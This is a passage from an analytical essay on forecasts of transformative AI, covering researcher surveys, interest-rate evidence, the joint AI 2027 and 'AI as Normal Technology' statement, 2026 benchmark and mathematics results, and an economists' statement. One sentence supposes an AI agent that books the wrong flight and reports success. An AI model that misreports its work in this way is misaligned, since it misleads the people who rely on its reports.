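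Another problem with long-range surveys is that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and answered according to what the wording brought to mind.

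In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. This shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but as a measurement of the danger it deserves no more confidence than the survey's dates.

### What interest rates imply

Some economists prefer to look for forecasts in market prices rather than surveys, because investors lose money when they are wrong and survey respondents do not. A high share price for an AI company shows only that investors expect profits. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish, proposes long-term interest rates as a better source of forecasts.

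They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here ρ is impatience, the extra value people put on having money sooner, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The term θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone comes to expect growth of 10% a year, the rate rises to 11%, because people who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If they instead expect growth to stay at 2% but see an 8% risk of extinction every year, the rate also rises to 11%, because people have less reason to save for years they may not live to see. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings.

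The formula can therefore test for a boom and a disaster together, but it cannot distinguish between them. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the long-term real rate on inflation-protected American government bonds was around 1.5%, and they concluded that investors did not expect AI to bring either outcome within about thirty years. They argued that either the market was right and the many readers who expected a boom or a disaster should change their minds, or it was wrong and those readers could profit by borrowing at low long-term rates before everyone else noticed.

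The argument is strong against someone who is almost sure of a transformation soon, but much weaker against someone who only thinks one is possible. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a dollar will be useless to them in thirty years, because they will be dead or so rich that it no longer matters. They would pay about 10% less today for a bond that pays a dollar then, which raises the annual interest rate over those thirty years by only about a third of a percentage point.

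| Chance that the dollar will be useless | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

An extra third of a percentage point would be undetectable among the effects of inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy. By 2025 the long-term real rate had risen to roughly 2.5%, but a large government deficit could explain that rise as easily as AI could. So low rates are good evidence that investors did not put a high probability on *AI 2027*'s timetable, but they are compatible with a risk of disaster that most people would find alarming.

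The formula also assumes that everyone shares in growth, so it ignores the fear of being left out. A programmer who thinks she might lose her job to AI while shareholders get rich has a reason to save more. If enough people do the same, interest rates fall. Low rates could then mean that people expect AI to have large effects and to leave them worse off.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examined how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made a boom or a disaster seem more likely, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may have come to expect less growth, or to see extreme outcomes, good and bad, as less likely. They found little sign that yields fell because investors became more uncertain about growth,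 which counts somewhat against fear as the explanation.

Their method is limited because there were few major releases in two years and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks. Investors may also have expected better models than they got, so yields could fall even after a release that impressed other people.

Doomers have a more basic objection, which is that nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that an investor can profit before the end, as soon as other people become worried and rates rise. She could also borrow money and spend it while she can. The bet on rates pays off only if other people become worried early enough. A few convinced investors can't move the market for government bonds by themselves, and they could go broke waiting. Market prices are therefore a fair summary of what most investors believe, but most had probably given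 the question little thought.

### Predictions that both camps share

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. They all expected that "in early 2029 the world will probably still look basically like it does today". The workshop led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November.

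Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what would happen if somebody built strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, even *AI 2027* predicts that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology, with people moving to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all, and that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if it arrived.

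Some of the shared expectations already look too cautious. Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match expert humans on nearly all existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The second score would put AI well ahead of the forecast on this benchmark, though the first is the fairer comparison with other companies' models.

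Both camps also expected, with some confidence, that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Whether this disproves the forecast depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much help the model had, but the forecast is at least in doubt more than two years early.

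Another shared expectation is harder to judge. Neither camp would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. "Reliably" here means as a travel agent would do it, without occasionally booking London and reporting success. A thousand successful bookings would not prove reliability, because the failures in question are rare and spectacular. The *AI 2027* camp thinks such flaws will probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

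The agreement makes it harder to judge which camp forecast better. If 2029 looks ordinary, both camps will have been right, and Narayanan and Kapoor should not get all the credit. *AI 2027* described strong AGI in 2027 as plausible but earlier than its writers expected. When it was published, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave strong AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By the joint statement seven months later, their dates had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

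The forecasters were sensible to change their forecast when the evidence changed, and they did so openly. But the date moved back by two to four years in seven months, so any single date is best treated as provisional. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, have been criticized for not giving a date. The AI Futures Project complains that it could not get them to give a probability and a date for transformative AI. They have since said that they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That forecast is clear enough to be proved wrong, but confirming it would take at least 50 years.

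### We Must Act Now

In July 2026 a much larger group made a looser forecast. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a four-sentence statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed.

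Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the signatories' full statement. They write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They mention large-scale job losses as a possible risk and much higher living standards as a possible benefit. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

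Every prediction in the text is qualified with "may" or "could", so nothing that happens in the next ten years could prove any of them wrong. This also explains how people with such different views could sign it. Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.7% over ten years, signed alongside people who expect an economic revolution. So did Cowen, who had recommended radical agnosticism, and Krugman, who once compared the internet to the fax machine. The signatures are good evidence that economists now take the possibility of a rapid transformation seriously, but not that most of the signatories expect one.

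Economists disagree when asked for testable predictions about AI. The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how it would affect the number of jobs, and eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recently said he was fairly sure AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far.

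The economist John Cochrane objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Smith refused to sign for a related reason. He thinks inventors can't know in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed. A committee that tried to favour the helpful kind would, in his view, hand out rewards more or less at random. Acemoglu, who helped revise the text, answers that AI companies are already steering, because they are trying to build systems that can do everything people do.

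Smith is right that nobody has a good record of predicting which jobs a new technology will affect, but governments don't always need such predictions. Without knowing which jobs will be lost, a government can tax wages less heavily, so that firms have less reason to replace workers, or improve support for people who lose their jobs. Smith's objection is much stronger against officials who choose between research projects.

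James Görgen, a Brazilian government adviser, makes a different complaint in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). He points out that the statement calls on everyone to act without assigning anyone a specific duty, although its signatories include executives of the companies building the technology. Those companies know more than anyone about what their next models can do. If their executives published dated forecasts of how many people they expected to employ, or of how much work their customers would hand over to AI, economists could check those forecasts in 2030.
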